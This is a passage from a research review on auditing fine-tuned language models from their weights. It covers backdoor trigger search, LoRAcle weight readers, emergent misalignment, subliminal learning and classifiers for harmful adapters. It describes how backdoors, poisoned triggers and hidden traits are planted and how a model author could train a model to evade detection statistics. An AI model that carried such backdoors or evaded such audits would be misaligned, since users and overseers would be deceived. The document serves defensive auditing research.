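Other studies have also found that the place where information appears in a model may not be what controls its behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that finding where a model seems to store a fact doesn't show which layer is best to edit to change it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features of their activations identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. The case for looking in the early layers is better supported. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language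 Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model combines the tokens of a nine-token trigger in the first 10 to 20 percent of its layers.

### Topics and situations

A trigger can also be a topic, and the results for classical music and Elon Musk suggest that this approach can help identify one if the topic has its own vocabulary. For the music backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues' top ten included "Bach", "Strauss", "concerto" and "sonata", from which an auditor could easily guess the topic. But it also included "Beatles", probably because the training data contained prompts about other music with normal answers. Similarly, the list for Musk included "Trump" and "Zuckerberg". An auditor could use these lists to find the general topic but would still have to work out exactly which subjects trigger the backdoor.

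Triggers based on style or sentence structure are harder to read from the weights. Jiang and colleagues found that these backdoors still depend partly on particular words, such as "when" and "if". Khilar's method would discard "if" because it is too short, and an auditor would learn little from "when" because it is so common.

Triggers that depend on a situation are even harder to read from the weights. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a model can learn to behave differently depending on the year in its instructions. Khilar's method and that of Petrowitsch and colleagues both discard numbers, so neither ranking could contain a year. Keeping the numbers might reveal one fixed year, but a condition such as "2026 or later" is not a token. A combination of topic and manner is not a token either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*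 (2026) studied a backdoor that responds to people who write obsessively about Harry Potter. Even a method that ran the model found only an ordinary question about one of the books, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

Theory is more encouraging about such conditions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that if an attacker can act only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with full access can reconstruct any trigger condition that training can install. But full access includes running the model, so this doesn't show that the weights alone are enough. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights.

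### What to do with a candidate word

Even a clean model's ranking has a top word, so an auditor has to test that word before concluding that the model has a backdoor. This requires running the suspect model, preferably without access to tools or a network. The auditor can add the word to many ordinary prompts and compare the answers with the suspect model's answers without the word and with the base model's answers. The audit then no longer relies on weights alone, but the ranking gives it a starting point that blind testing lacks.

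A real trigger could still fail this test. "Ledger" alone might do nothing, because the model learned to answer correctly after "Basalt ledger:". Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor in minutes by trying obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to pair with "ledger". The missing parts of the trigger may be among the lower-ranked candidates, as they were in the contest. The result also depends on the test prompts, because Khilar's model misbehaves only by agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Adding the full trigger to a plain question about Peru's capital would probably still produce "Lima".

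An auditor doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to misbehave after a phrase about ducks. The model gave misaligned answers 17.5 percent of the time after that phrase and 23.8 percent of the time after a variation, "it quacks like a duck". Any phrase that reliably switches on harmful behaviour is reason enough to reject a model, even if its author didn't plant it.

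If a host wants to keep the model, the simplest defence is to delete the confirmed word from every prompt. On six of Khilar's models, this cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 5 percent, while editing the weights so that they no longer respond to the word cut it to 10 percent. Accuracy on questions about capitals did not fall, but deletion is impractical when users need the word, as customers of an accounting service need "ledger". Deleting words also does little when the trigger is a topic.

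If no candidate activates a backdoor, the auditor learns much less. The trigger may be a number or a situation, or the test prompts may have been the wrong kind. The model's author may also have known about the statistic and trained the model to score low on it.

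## Can a language model be trained to read a delta and describe it?

A ranked list of words can suggest a trigger, but the auditor still has to work out how the suspect responds to it. It would be easier to ask in plain English what the fine-tune taught the model. In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues trained language models to answer such questions from an adapter's weights. These models can often name the topic of a narrow fine-tune, and sometimes a hidden behaviour or a trigger. They also give many wrong answers, and an auditor with only the weights cannot tell which ones are right.

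### From an adapter to direction tokens

A LoRAcle, or weight reader, is a copy of the base model with an adapter of its own. The documentation for *LoRAcle*, the version for Qwen3-Coder-30B, describes how to build one:

1. The developers train thousands of adapters, each on a few web documents, and pair each adapter with a question and answer about its documents.
2. They compress each adapter into direction tokens. In every layer they keep the 16 strongest directions on seven "sides": the input directions of the five matrices that read the activations passing between layers, and the output directions of the two matrices that write back to them.
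3. They give the base model a prompt with one placeholder (a question mark) for each direction token. After an early layer, they add each direction to the activation at its placeholder.
4. They train an adapter with about 214 million weights on this base model, so that it produces the right answer to the question.

For Qwen3-14B, 16 directions × 40 layers × 7 sides gives 4,480 direction tokens. Each token is a list of 5,120 numbers, the same length as one of the model's activations, so the developers can add a token directly to an activation.

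The method scales each direction to the length of the activation before adding it. Suppose the activation at a placeholder is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the direction token is (0, 10). The token is scaled to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). This scaling removes the direction's strength. Labels in the prompt indicate which directions are strongest, but not how strong they are. The tokens also omit the delta's sign. The Qwen3-Coder version computes its directions from Gram matrices, which are the same for a delta and its exact negative. The two deltas therefore produce identical tokens, even though they change the model in opposite ways.

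Direction tokens have meaning only inside the base model they came from. A hosting service would therefore need to train a separate reader for every base model it supports.

### Does the reader use the weights?

A model trained on thousands of questions and answers can write plausible answers without using the weights. A test of the Qwen3-Coder version checked for this by measuring its loss on the correct answers for 181 adapters that were not in its training data. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the correct answer, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, so lower is better. The measurement was repeated with each adapter's direction tokens replaced by another adapter's, and then by random ones.

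| Direction tokens | Loss | Typical probability of each answer token |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's own | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| Random | 2.49 | 8.3% |
| Another adapter's | 2.68 | 6.9% |

Tokens from the adapter being described make each token of the correct answer about twice as likely as random tokens do. Tokens from a different adapter make the correct answer less likely than random tokens do, because the reader starts to describe the wrong fine-tune. Both results are good evidence that the reader uses the weights.

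The documentation emphasises the difference of about 0.87 between the first and last rows, but part of that comes from the wrong tokens misleading the reader. The difference between the right tokens and random ones, 0.69, better measures how much the right ones help. Even that may be too high, since the reader was not trained to handle random tokens. A reader trained on the same questions with no tokens would be a fairer comparison.

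The same control has exposed readers that learned nothing from the weights. ceselder's *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, on Hugging Face, reports that a reader for Olmo-3.1-32B had the same loss with right and wrong tokens at the usual injection strength. Doubling the strength, which would turn (3, 9) in the example into (3, 14), gave a loss of 1.926 with the right tokens and 2.470 with the wrong ones on 150 held-out adapters.

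Another reader failed after training on adapters of ranks 1 to 32. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* attributes the failure to token strengths that varied 32-fold across ranks, and reports that a different scaling rule for the adapters fixed it. This explanation is puzzling because the same documentation describes the tokens as normalised before injection. The new rule also changes how strongly adapters of each rank train, which may be why it helped. A failed reader can still write fluent answers, so an auditor should see the result of this control before trusting them.

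A reader that passes the control can still get details wrong. The Olmo reader correctly described an adapter trained on stone-crushing machinery, mentioning jaw crushers, granite and aggregate production, but it can get names wrong. The Qwen3-Coder version, according to its documentation, may also describe the correct event but attach the wrong person to it.

### One right answer in six

AuditBench is a harder test because its 56 models have hidden behaviours rather than new knowledge from web pages. To test the dynamic-rank reader, ceselder asked it three questions about each model, sampled two answers per question, and compared all six answers with a reference description of the behaviour. The any-answer score is the share of models for which at least one answer matches. The per-answer score is the share of all answers that match.

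The reader gave at least one correct answer for 27 of the 56 models, an any-answer score of 48.2 percent. Overall, 44 of its 336 answers were correct, a per-answer score of 13.1 percent. On those 27 models, it averaged fewer than two correct answers out of six.

An any-answer score rises with the number of attempts. If each answer had an independent 13.1 percent chance of being right, six answers would include a correct one for 57 percent of models, and 20 answers would for 94 percent. Someone who knew the 14 possible behaviours could score 43 percent by picking six of them at random for each model. But the reader's 48.2 percent is unlikely to come from guessing, because the reader had no such list and the earlier version that ignored its tokens scored zero on AuditBench.

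The any-answer score is a reasonable measure for an auditor who can run the suspect model, because testing six answers is much easier than searching for a hidden behaviour with no leads. An auditor restricted to the weights needs the per-answer score. For 100 models like these, that auditor would have 600 descriptions, about 79 of them correct, and no way to tell which. Picking the most common description for each model might help if the reader's mistakes varied, but the reader may repeat the same mistake.

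Other training recipes do much better. One uses 10,802 adapters that each give the model a persona. Each adapter was trained to match the probabilities that Qwen3-14B gives its 20 most likely next tokens when the persona is in its prompt (ceselder, *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*). Another recipe uses reinforcement learning to reward the reader for correct descriptions. In *blessed_run_2*, ceselder (2026) calls it the best so far as of April 2026.

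| Reader for Qwen3-14B | Any-answer score | Per-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-rank | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| Persona adapters | 72.8% | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 56.0% |

At 56 percent, a single answer is more likely to be right than wrong, which makes the reader far more useful without a follow-up test. But the result probably overstates how well it would do on new models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers both in training and in the test, so the reader may have learned partly what this judge accepts. The developers also chose the checkpoint by its scores on the test sets. On 22 other models, unlike those in its training data, it scored 45.5 percent by any answer and 27.4 percent per answer. (The test used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, so two answers to the same question should be identical. The reader therefore had about three real attempts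 at each AuditBench model, not six.)

Scores also depend on the reference description. ceselder warns that using looser paraphrases of the hidden behaviours as references inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. Because AuditBench contains no ordinary fine-tunes, none of these scores measures how often the reader attributes a sinister behaviour to a harmless fine-tune.

The reinforcement-learning reader could also describe some triggers. It gave the right one at least once for 12 of 20 backdoored models, and 30 percent of its individual answers were right. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles are the first tool to have real success at describing semantic triggers, such as topics or situations. Goel and colleagues' method had failed on all its triggers, but those were arbitrary three-digit codes with no meaning to describe. The new ability is also fragile. After five more cycles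 of training, the share of models for which the reader gave the right trigger at least once fell from 60 to 35 percent.

### More adapters and the most salient change

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that performance improves smoothly as the number of training adapters grows to 100,000, and that using more may require changes to the method. The improvement was less smooth in a smaller experiment, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, where the per-answer score on AuditBench was 4.8 percent with 2,500 adapters, 8.3 with 5,000, 7.1 with 7,500, 8.9 with 10,000 and 9.8 with 25,000. The documentation calls this rise steady despite the dip at 7,500. Over the same range, the per-answer score for triggers fell from 15.0 to 6.2 percent, but this could be due to chance because only 20 of the models had backdoors.

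The largest run also differed from the four smaller ones in taking one training step for every eight adapters instead of every four. How the adapters are trained seems to matter more than how many there are. When persona adapters were trained simply to imitate sample text, going from about 1,000 to 11,000 lowered the any-answer score from 59.4 to 52.3 percent. When they were trained to match probabilities, the score rose from 67.0 to 72.8 percent.

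The reader also needs more than the strongest few directions. The dynamic-rank reader's any-answer score was 8.9 percent with one direction per side, 35.7 percent with 16, and 42.9 percent with 48. It fell to 32.1 percent with 64, twice as many as the reader was given in training. Small differences in this test mean little, because the same checkpoint scored 35.7 and 48.2 percent in two tests with 32 directions each.

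Full fine-tunes often spread their changes over many more directions than this. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles can describe some behaviours learned in a full fine-tune, an encouraging result for readers trained only on adapters. But a hosting service would want to know which behaviours they miss, because truncation can remove the ones the service is looking for.

Two other weaknesses apply to any kind of fine-tune. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles are prone to hallucination and currently describe only the most salient changes in behaviour, which makes them less useful for fine-tunes that teach many things at once. For example, if a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 customer-service conversations and an attacker adds 200 examples of a backdoor, a reader could correctly answer "customer service" without revealing the attack. Most of the reader's training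 answers are summaries of the documents, so it gets little practice at mentioning rare exceptions.

A small change can still be salient. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles can detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Scaling the direction tokens may help, because it brings a weak delta up to the same strength as a strong one. A small change would then be easy to see when no larger change competes with it. This does not work for every kind of change, and ceselder notes that all the readers in the persona family missed a model with emergent misalignment.

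### Frontier models and plain-text weights

Training a reader takes thousands of labelled adapters for each base model, so a general-purpose model that could read weights without special training would be convenient. LoRAcles are specially trained, so their success is not evidence that a general-purpose model can do this. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) makes the same point about specially trained readers in general.

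In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks do from their raw weights. Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiments in a three-day sprint. In 12 of 12 runs each, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the game a small network had learned to play. Their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within each matrix.

Much of this was easy because each first-layer weight belongs to a known square of the game board, so a simple heatmap shows a person where the objects are. On networks trained for three new games, Astra identified the layout but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player has to choose the "no-op" action to whack them. An auditor needs to know the rules a model follows, and a language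 model's weights are harder to read because they don't correspond to squares on a board.

For the audit of language models described earlier, Goworek and colleagues used pairs of 190-million-parameter models, one of which was poisoned to write gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra scored 10 out of 10 on the model poisoned during training, which is very unlikely to be luck. It scored 7 out of 10 on the model poisoned by later fine-tuning, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

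Goworek and colleagues think the difference comes from how far the poisoned model's weights are from the clean model's. The first poisoned model was trained separately from its clean counterpart, so their weights differ a great deal. The second is the clean model with a little extra training. Weight-delta audits usually involve this second kind of model, and Astra's result on it could be luck. The test was also easier than a real audit, because exactly one of the two models was known to be poisoned.

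Astra's explanations were wrong even when its choice was right. In the model poisoned during training, it noticed that a few special tokens had trained embeddings, though they rarely appear in ordinary text, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. Their embeddings had probably been trained by the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. In the fine-tuned model, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

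Astra chose correctly between a malicious and a harmless adapter in 23 of 32 runs, which is better than chance. But Goworek and colleagues made only two adapters of each kind, so the 32 runs cover four pairs and are weak evidence about other adapters. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor, Astra chose correctly in 13 of 32 runs at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. It did not find the keyword or describe the hidden behaviour in any of these 64 runs.

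Tools might help, since Astra had to do this audit without running any code. In another experiment, Astra and Opus 5.5 could analyse weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Each translated a network that plays Breakout into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. However, that network was unusually easy to read because Astra had written it by hand and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas training usually changes nearly all of a network's weights.

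### Recovering the document behind an adapter

A correct one-sentence description may still leave out the instruction that matters. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the full text of agent skills, which are short documents that tell a language model how to handle a type of task, such as reviewing code. Developers can compile a skill into an adapter to save space in the prompt, but then users can no longer read its instructions.

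The table shows the share of key instructions each method recovered from adapters for 37 skills, as scored by a judge model. As with LoRAcles, the control uses an adapter for a different skill.

| Method | Runs the suspect? | Right adapter | Another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer with a learned encoding of the weights | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Writer with keywords | No | 16.1% | 3.3% |
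| Writer with keywords and retrieved instructions | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and retrieved text | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The first three methods are weight-only. The Executing Writer, which produces the paper's strongest results, runs the fine-tuned model. It attaches the adapter to its base model and trains a second small adapter to make the combined model write the document. An auditor who wants to avoid running the fine-tuned model should therefore expect to recover about 22 percent of the instructions, rather than the 44 percent recovered with the Executing Writer.

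When given the wrong adapter as a control, the first method recovers just as much, so it must be writing instructions that are common to many skills. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues estimate that the encoding passed on about one bit of information for a 1,000-token document, while naming one of their 11,000 training skills would take more than 13 bits.

The keyword method does use the weights. Adapters for different skills are mostly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 (1 means identical directions). The method therefore subtracts the average adapter and looks up which words the remaining output directions promote. Of the top 40 words, 73 percent appeared in the adapter's own document and 11 percent in other documents. Without the subtraction, only 40 percent appeared in the adapter's own document. Khilar's trigger search needs clean reference fine-tunes for a similar reason.

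A separate network matched all 37 adapters to the correct documents from a list of 237. A hosting service could use this kind of matching to check that an adapter contains the skill its publisher claims, without running the adapter. But the match identifies only the skill as a whole. If someone added a line to a document telling the model to send passwords to an outside server, an adapter made from the altered document might still match the original.

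The learned encoding failed, which is surprising because LoRAcles succeeded with a similar number of training adapters. This may be because LoRAcles put each direction directly into the base model's activations, where the model may already be able to interpret it, while the encoder had to learn a translation from scratch. LoRAcles also had an easier task, because describing a topic takes far less information than writing out a document.

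Most of the adapters in the table were trained to store their document's text. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also made adapters that learned only from answers written with the document in view, which they say is more common in practice. Attaching these adapters gave 47 to 58 percent of the benefit of having the document in the prompt, so they had learned much of the skill. Yet the Executing Writer recovered only 1 to 2 percent of the instructions in prose, even though it ran the adapters. An adapter with a backdoor also usually learns from examples of the behaviour, so results on adapters that store text may be a poor guide to backdoored ones.

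LoRAcles seem less affected by this difference. In ceselder's breakdown of AuditBench results, the reinforcement-learning reader averages a success rate of about 61 percent for models trained on documents about their behaviour and 50 percent for models trained on example conversations.

Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also tested whether the weights would reveal a hidden habit. They trained an adapter to play a text-based household game and to type "inventory" just before the winning move. When they converted the delta's directions into words, "inventory" ranked first. But it also ranked first for an adapter without the habit, as did most of the game's other commands.

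## Can a delta show that a fine-tune is harmful or misaligned?

A backdoor detector such as the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues checks for signs of a planted trigger, and a weight reader is meant to describe what a fine-tune taught. It is harder to tell from a delta whether the result is harmful, because harm depends on how the whole model behaves in many situations, and the delta contains only what changed. In one small set of adapters, statistics of the delta correlated with harmful behaviour. But LoRAcles missed a model with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general.

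### Why harm is harder to detect than change

Some harmful behaviour comes from the base model. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with certain requests for hateful or violent content when the user framed them as educational, both on its own and with adapters trained on ordinary data. Subtraction cancels whatever the fine-tuned model and the base model share, so the delta contains no trace of this behaviour.

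Harmless data can also make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film reviews or code. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), one explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, so later training easily disturbs it. An auditor who correctly inferred from the delta that a model was trained on school mathematics would have no reason to suspect that it had become less safe.

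If safety had its own directions in the weights, an auditor could check whether a fine-tune had disturbed them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the delta from each model's original safety training with the deltas from later fine-tuning on mathematics and on harmful answers. The harmful delta overlapped most with the mathematics delta, although it would be expected to overlap most with the safety delta because harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training. They also fine-tuned models on mathematics data mixed with 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the main safety-training directions from the result. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

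So the directions a fine-tune uses don't show whether it is harmful. Other tests based on weights still might, because the overlap measure ignores sign. A delta and its negative use the same directions and overlap perfectly, but if adding a small delta makes a model refuse more requests, subtracting it should make the model refuse fewer. A detector that accounts for sign could in principle distinguish them.

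### Thirty-eight adapters for one model

Paul tested whether statistics of the delta can identify what a fine-tune was for and predict how harmful it is. The adapters all had rank 8 and changed the query and value matrices in all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Most of the harmful adapters came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Paul swapped the labels so that the model learned to prefer the worse answer. Paul made the steering adapters without training, by measuring how the model's activations differed between contrasting prompts and writing that difference directly into the adapter's matrices.

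| Kind of adapter | Number | Method | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO towards more harmful answers | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO towards less helpful answers | 15.3% |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Activation difference | Output was incoherent |
| Sycophancy steering | 4 | Activation difference | Output was incoherent |

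The other four adapters were left over from a pilot study. For each matrix, Paul calculated the delta's size, how evenly its strength was spread, and how closely its strongest output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression separated healthy adapters from all the others with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was also 1.00 for all six pairings of healthy, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering adapters. The output directions mattered most, with about 30 times the weight of the size measures. In the pilot, size alone could not separate the two DPO goals, because it mainly reflected how long Paul had trained each adapter.

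These perfect scores are limited evidence. The test set for telling the two DPO goals apart had only five adapters. A classifier using only the value matrices had an AUC of 0.83 on it, which probably means it ranked five of six pairs correctly. All the DPO adapters also used the same random seed, and each run had just 200 training examples, which the longest runs would have gone through about 80 times. If runs with the same goal shared those examples, as seems likely, each test adapter was a longer or shorter version of a run the classifier had already seen.

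The bigger problem is that Paul made every healthy adapter with supervised fine-tuning and every working harmful one with DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise DPO. Comparing adapters trained for the two DPO goals avoids this, but each goal had its own set of prompts, so the classifier may have recognised the subject matter instead of the preference for bad answers.

DPO adapters trained with correct preference labels would have been a good control, and possibly a difficult one. At the first training step, swapping the preferred and rejected answers exactly reverses the gradient. An adapter that makes the model safer and one that makes it more harmful would therefore start out as exact negatives of each other, with identical singular values. After further training they would no longer be exact negatives, but it is not clear how soon a classifier could identify the harmful one.

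Paul also trained a classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the steering adapters. It scored every steering adapter below every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. PEFTGuard's scores had reversed in the same way on AdaLoRA adapters. Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO adapters would classify steering attacks as safe. The AUC alone doesn't show this, because the steering adapters could score below the DPO adapters and still well above the healthy ones. The steering adapters also didn't work as attacks. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, labelled 99.4 percent of their answers unsafe, but the answers were mostly meaningless repetition, and GPT-4o found none of 300 harmful. Even so, the experiment gives a hosting service no reason to trust such a classifier on adapters made by a new method.

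### What the correlation of 0.72 means

To measure harm, Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had Llama Guard judge the answers. Models trained towards harmful answers complied more the longer they were trained, up to about 1,000 steps. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score and the share of requests answered had a rank correlation of 0.72, above the 0.60 threshold for success that Paul had set in advance. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

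This correlation is little evidence that the score measures the severity of harm. The healthy adapters all scored near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999, so the score was practically a yes-or-no label. If all 14 DPO models had complied more than all ten healthy ones, a yes-or-no label would have reached a correlation of 0.85 without distinguishing mild cases from severe ones. Paul acknowledges that the result mainly reflects the boundary between the two groups.

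The correlation does support the narrower claim that the adapters the classifier flagged in this collection were more harmful on average than those it passed. But the classifier scored the six inverted-helpfulness adapters just as high, although their rate of answering harmful requests was only 4.1 percentage points above that of the healthy ones. An auditor who read the score as a probability of harm would greatly overstate their danger. These adapters may be worse in ways HEx-PHI doesn't measure, such as unhelpfulness, but an auditor can't tell from the score which kind of problem to expect.

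Size was a better guide to severity, but only among adapters trained towards the same goal. For the inverted-harmlessness adapters, the norm of the delta had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. This is unsurprising, because both increase with training time. To use the norm this way, an auditor would first have to know that the adapter was trained towards harmful answers, because ordinary adapters can be just as large. In Paul's pilot, an adapter trained towards harm for 600 steps had a norm within 4 percent of the healthy average.

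### Emergent misalignment

In the experiment that introduced the term "emergent misalignment", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Two fine-tunes on nearly identical text can therefore differ greatly in how harmful they are.

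A very small delta can cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model with a single rank-1 adapter. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) produced it in a 32-billion-parameter model by changing only one layer. Deltas this small should be as easy to read as any, but an auditor still has to work out what the direction represents in the model.

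*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research group FAR, offers a possible explanation for how such a small change has such a broad effect. The hypothesis is that LoRA has limited capacity to create new features, so it amplifies a malicious persona that the model already has. Nadaf found support for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define directions. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

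If this is right, most of what makes the model misaligned was already in the base model, and the delta only activates it. An auditor would then need to know which directions in the base model correspond to a bad persona. Finding them may be possible, because different fine-tunes seem to use similar ones. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and found that their activations shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters). *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* also finds a large shared component, along with parts specific to each subject.

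These similarities are in activations, and the evidence from the weights is less clear. The part of the delta that Nadaf matched to the persona made up only 0.3 percent of the total change, and subtracting it did not make the models less misaligned. Nadaf did find that the three fine-tunes' changes are heavily concentrated in a small set of shared weight directions. But this set was built from the same three models, so it might not help an auditor recognise a fourth.

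Another of Nadaf's measurements is close to what a weight-only audit might use. It is the cosine similarity between a change in the weights and the direction that would make the base model prefer misaligned answers, which an auditor could compute without running the fine-tuned model. The first training step on insecure code scored 0.0192, but a step on harmless chat scored 0.0233. The finished deltas of the three misaligned models scored lower than either. Comparing a single step with a complete fine-tune is not entirely fair, but a detector based on this score would probably flag harmless chat before it flagged the misaligned models.

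The purpose given for the training data had a slight effect on the first training step. The step pointed more towards misaligned answers when the same code was presented as ordinary help than when it was presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7 percent of what the two steps had in common. It also did not carry over to the trained models' answers. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for those trained on the ordinary-help version. Even an auditor who could read the purpose from the delta would have picked the wrong models as more misaligned.

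Rao and colleagues looked for a sign of misalignment in how an adapter's weights change during training. Earlier work had found a sudden turn in the weights at about the time a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a turn at step 200, but it did not coincide with the start of the bad behaviour, and later phases of training showed many turns whether the model was getting better or worse. The test also needs intermediate versions from training, which a host would rarely have.

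The subject of the training data doesn't determine how far the misalignment spreads. cds-jb published two adapters for Qwen3-14B, *em-risky_financial-narrow* and *em-risky_financial-broad*, both trained on harmful advice about personal finance. Training for the narrow adapter added a penalty for departing from the base model's answers to general questions, and its misalignment stays within finance. The broad adapter was trained without that penalty and became misaligned on unrelated questions too. A reader that answered "harmful financial advice" for both would be right but would miss the broad adapter's misalignment outside finance, which is the more serious problem.

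LoRAcles did worse than that on a similar model, em_finance_v2. According to ceselder, every reader in the persona family missed it. This is surprising because emergent misalignment looks like a change of persona. The training personas may have been mostly ordinary people rather than malicious ones. The loss of sign could also matter, because a shift towards recklessness and an equal shift towards caution could produce the same direction tokens. We can't tell from one missed model which explanation is right or how often the readers would fail on others. But the miss does mean a clean report from a LoRAcle is no evidence that a model is free of emergent misalignment.

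### Traits that never appear in the training data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal much more often. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment can spread in the same way. Someone who checked the training data would see only numbers, so the delta is an obvious place to look.

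Testing the student's behaviour can also miss the trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about animals when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. The system prompt acted much like an unintended trigger.

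The trait was concentrated in the strongest part of the delta. When Nief and colleagues kept only the first singular direction of each matrix, adapters with ranks below 64 retained most of the effect. This is encouraging for weight readers, which keep the strongest directions. But the researchers already knew which animal to look for and measured the effect by running the model with the truncated adapter, so their result doesn't show that an auditor could identify the trait from the delta alone.

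*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) suggests a way to narrow down the trait. It compares the constant part of each student's change with the change that the teacher's system prompt causes in the base model. Across 30 students, the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.63, and each student was closer to its own teacher than to two other teachers with traits of the same type. An auditor with a list of suspected traits could write a prompt for each one and look for the best match. This would miss any trait not on the list. The comparison also uses activations, so the auditor would probably have to run the suspect model.

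Researchers disagree about how far the problem extends beyond LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared with full fine-tuning, and call it an artifact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied teachers whose trait came from a vector added to their activations, and found that full fine-tuning could pass this vector on, though less consistently. *Subliminal Steering* also used such a vector and found that the trait survived full fine-tuning. A host therefore can't assume that full fine-tunes are free of hidden traits.

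*LoRAcles* reports success with subliminal learning, which is still the most direct evidence for weight-only reading. But the readers failed on em_finance_v2, so misalignment passed on through numbers could be much harder to detect than a liking for one animal.

### Which harms have a known signature?

Weights are most useful for detecting harm when the subject of the training data is itself harmful. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a method for screening image adapters for child sexual abuse material. The method uses the strongest singular direction of an adapter's delta to identify the subject the adapter learned, without generating any images. It still works if the weights are rescaled or stored at lower precision. Developers can train it on substitute subjects, so they don't have to handle illegal images. Few harms in language models are as clear-cut.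 A fine-tune on extremist writing, for example, might produce propaganda or help a moderator recognise it.

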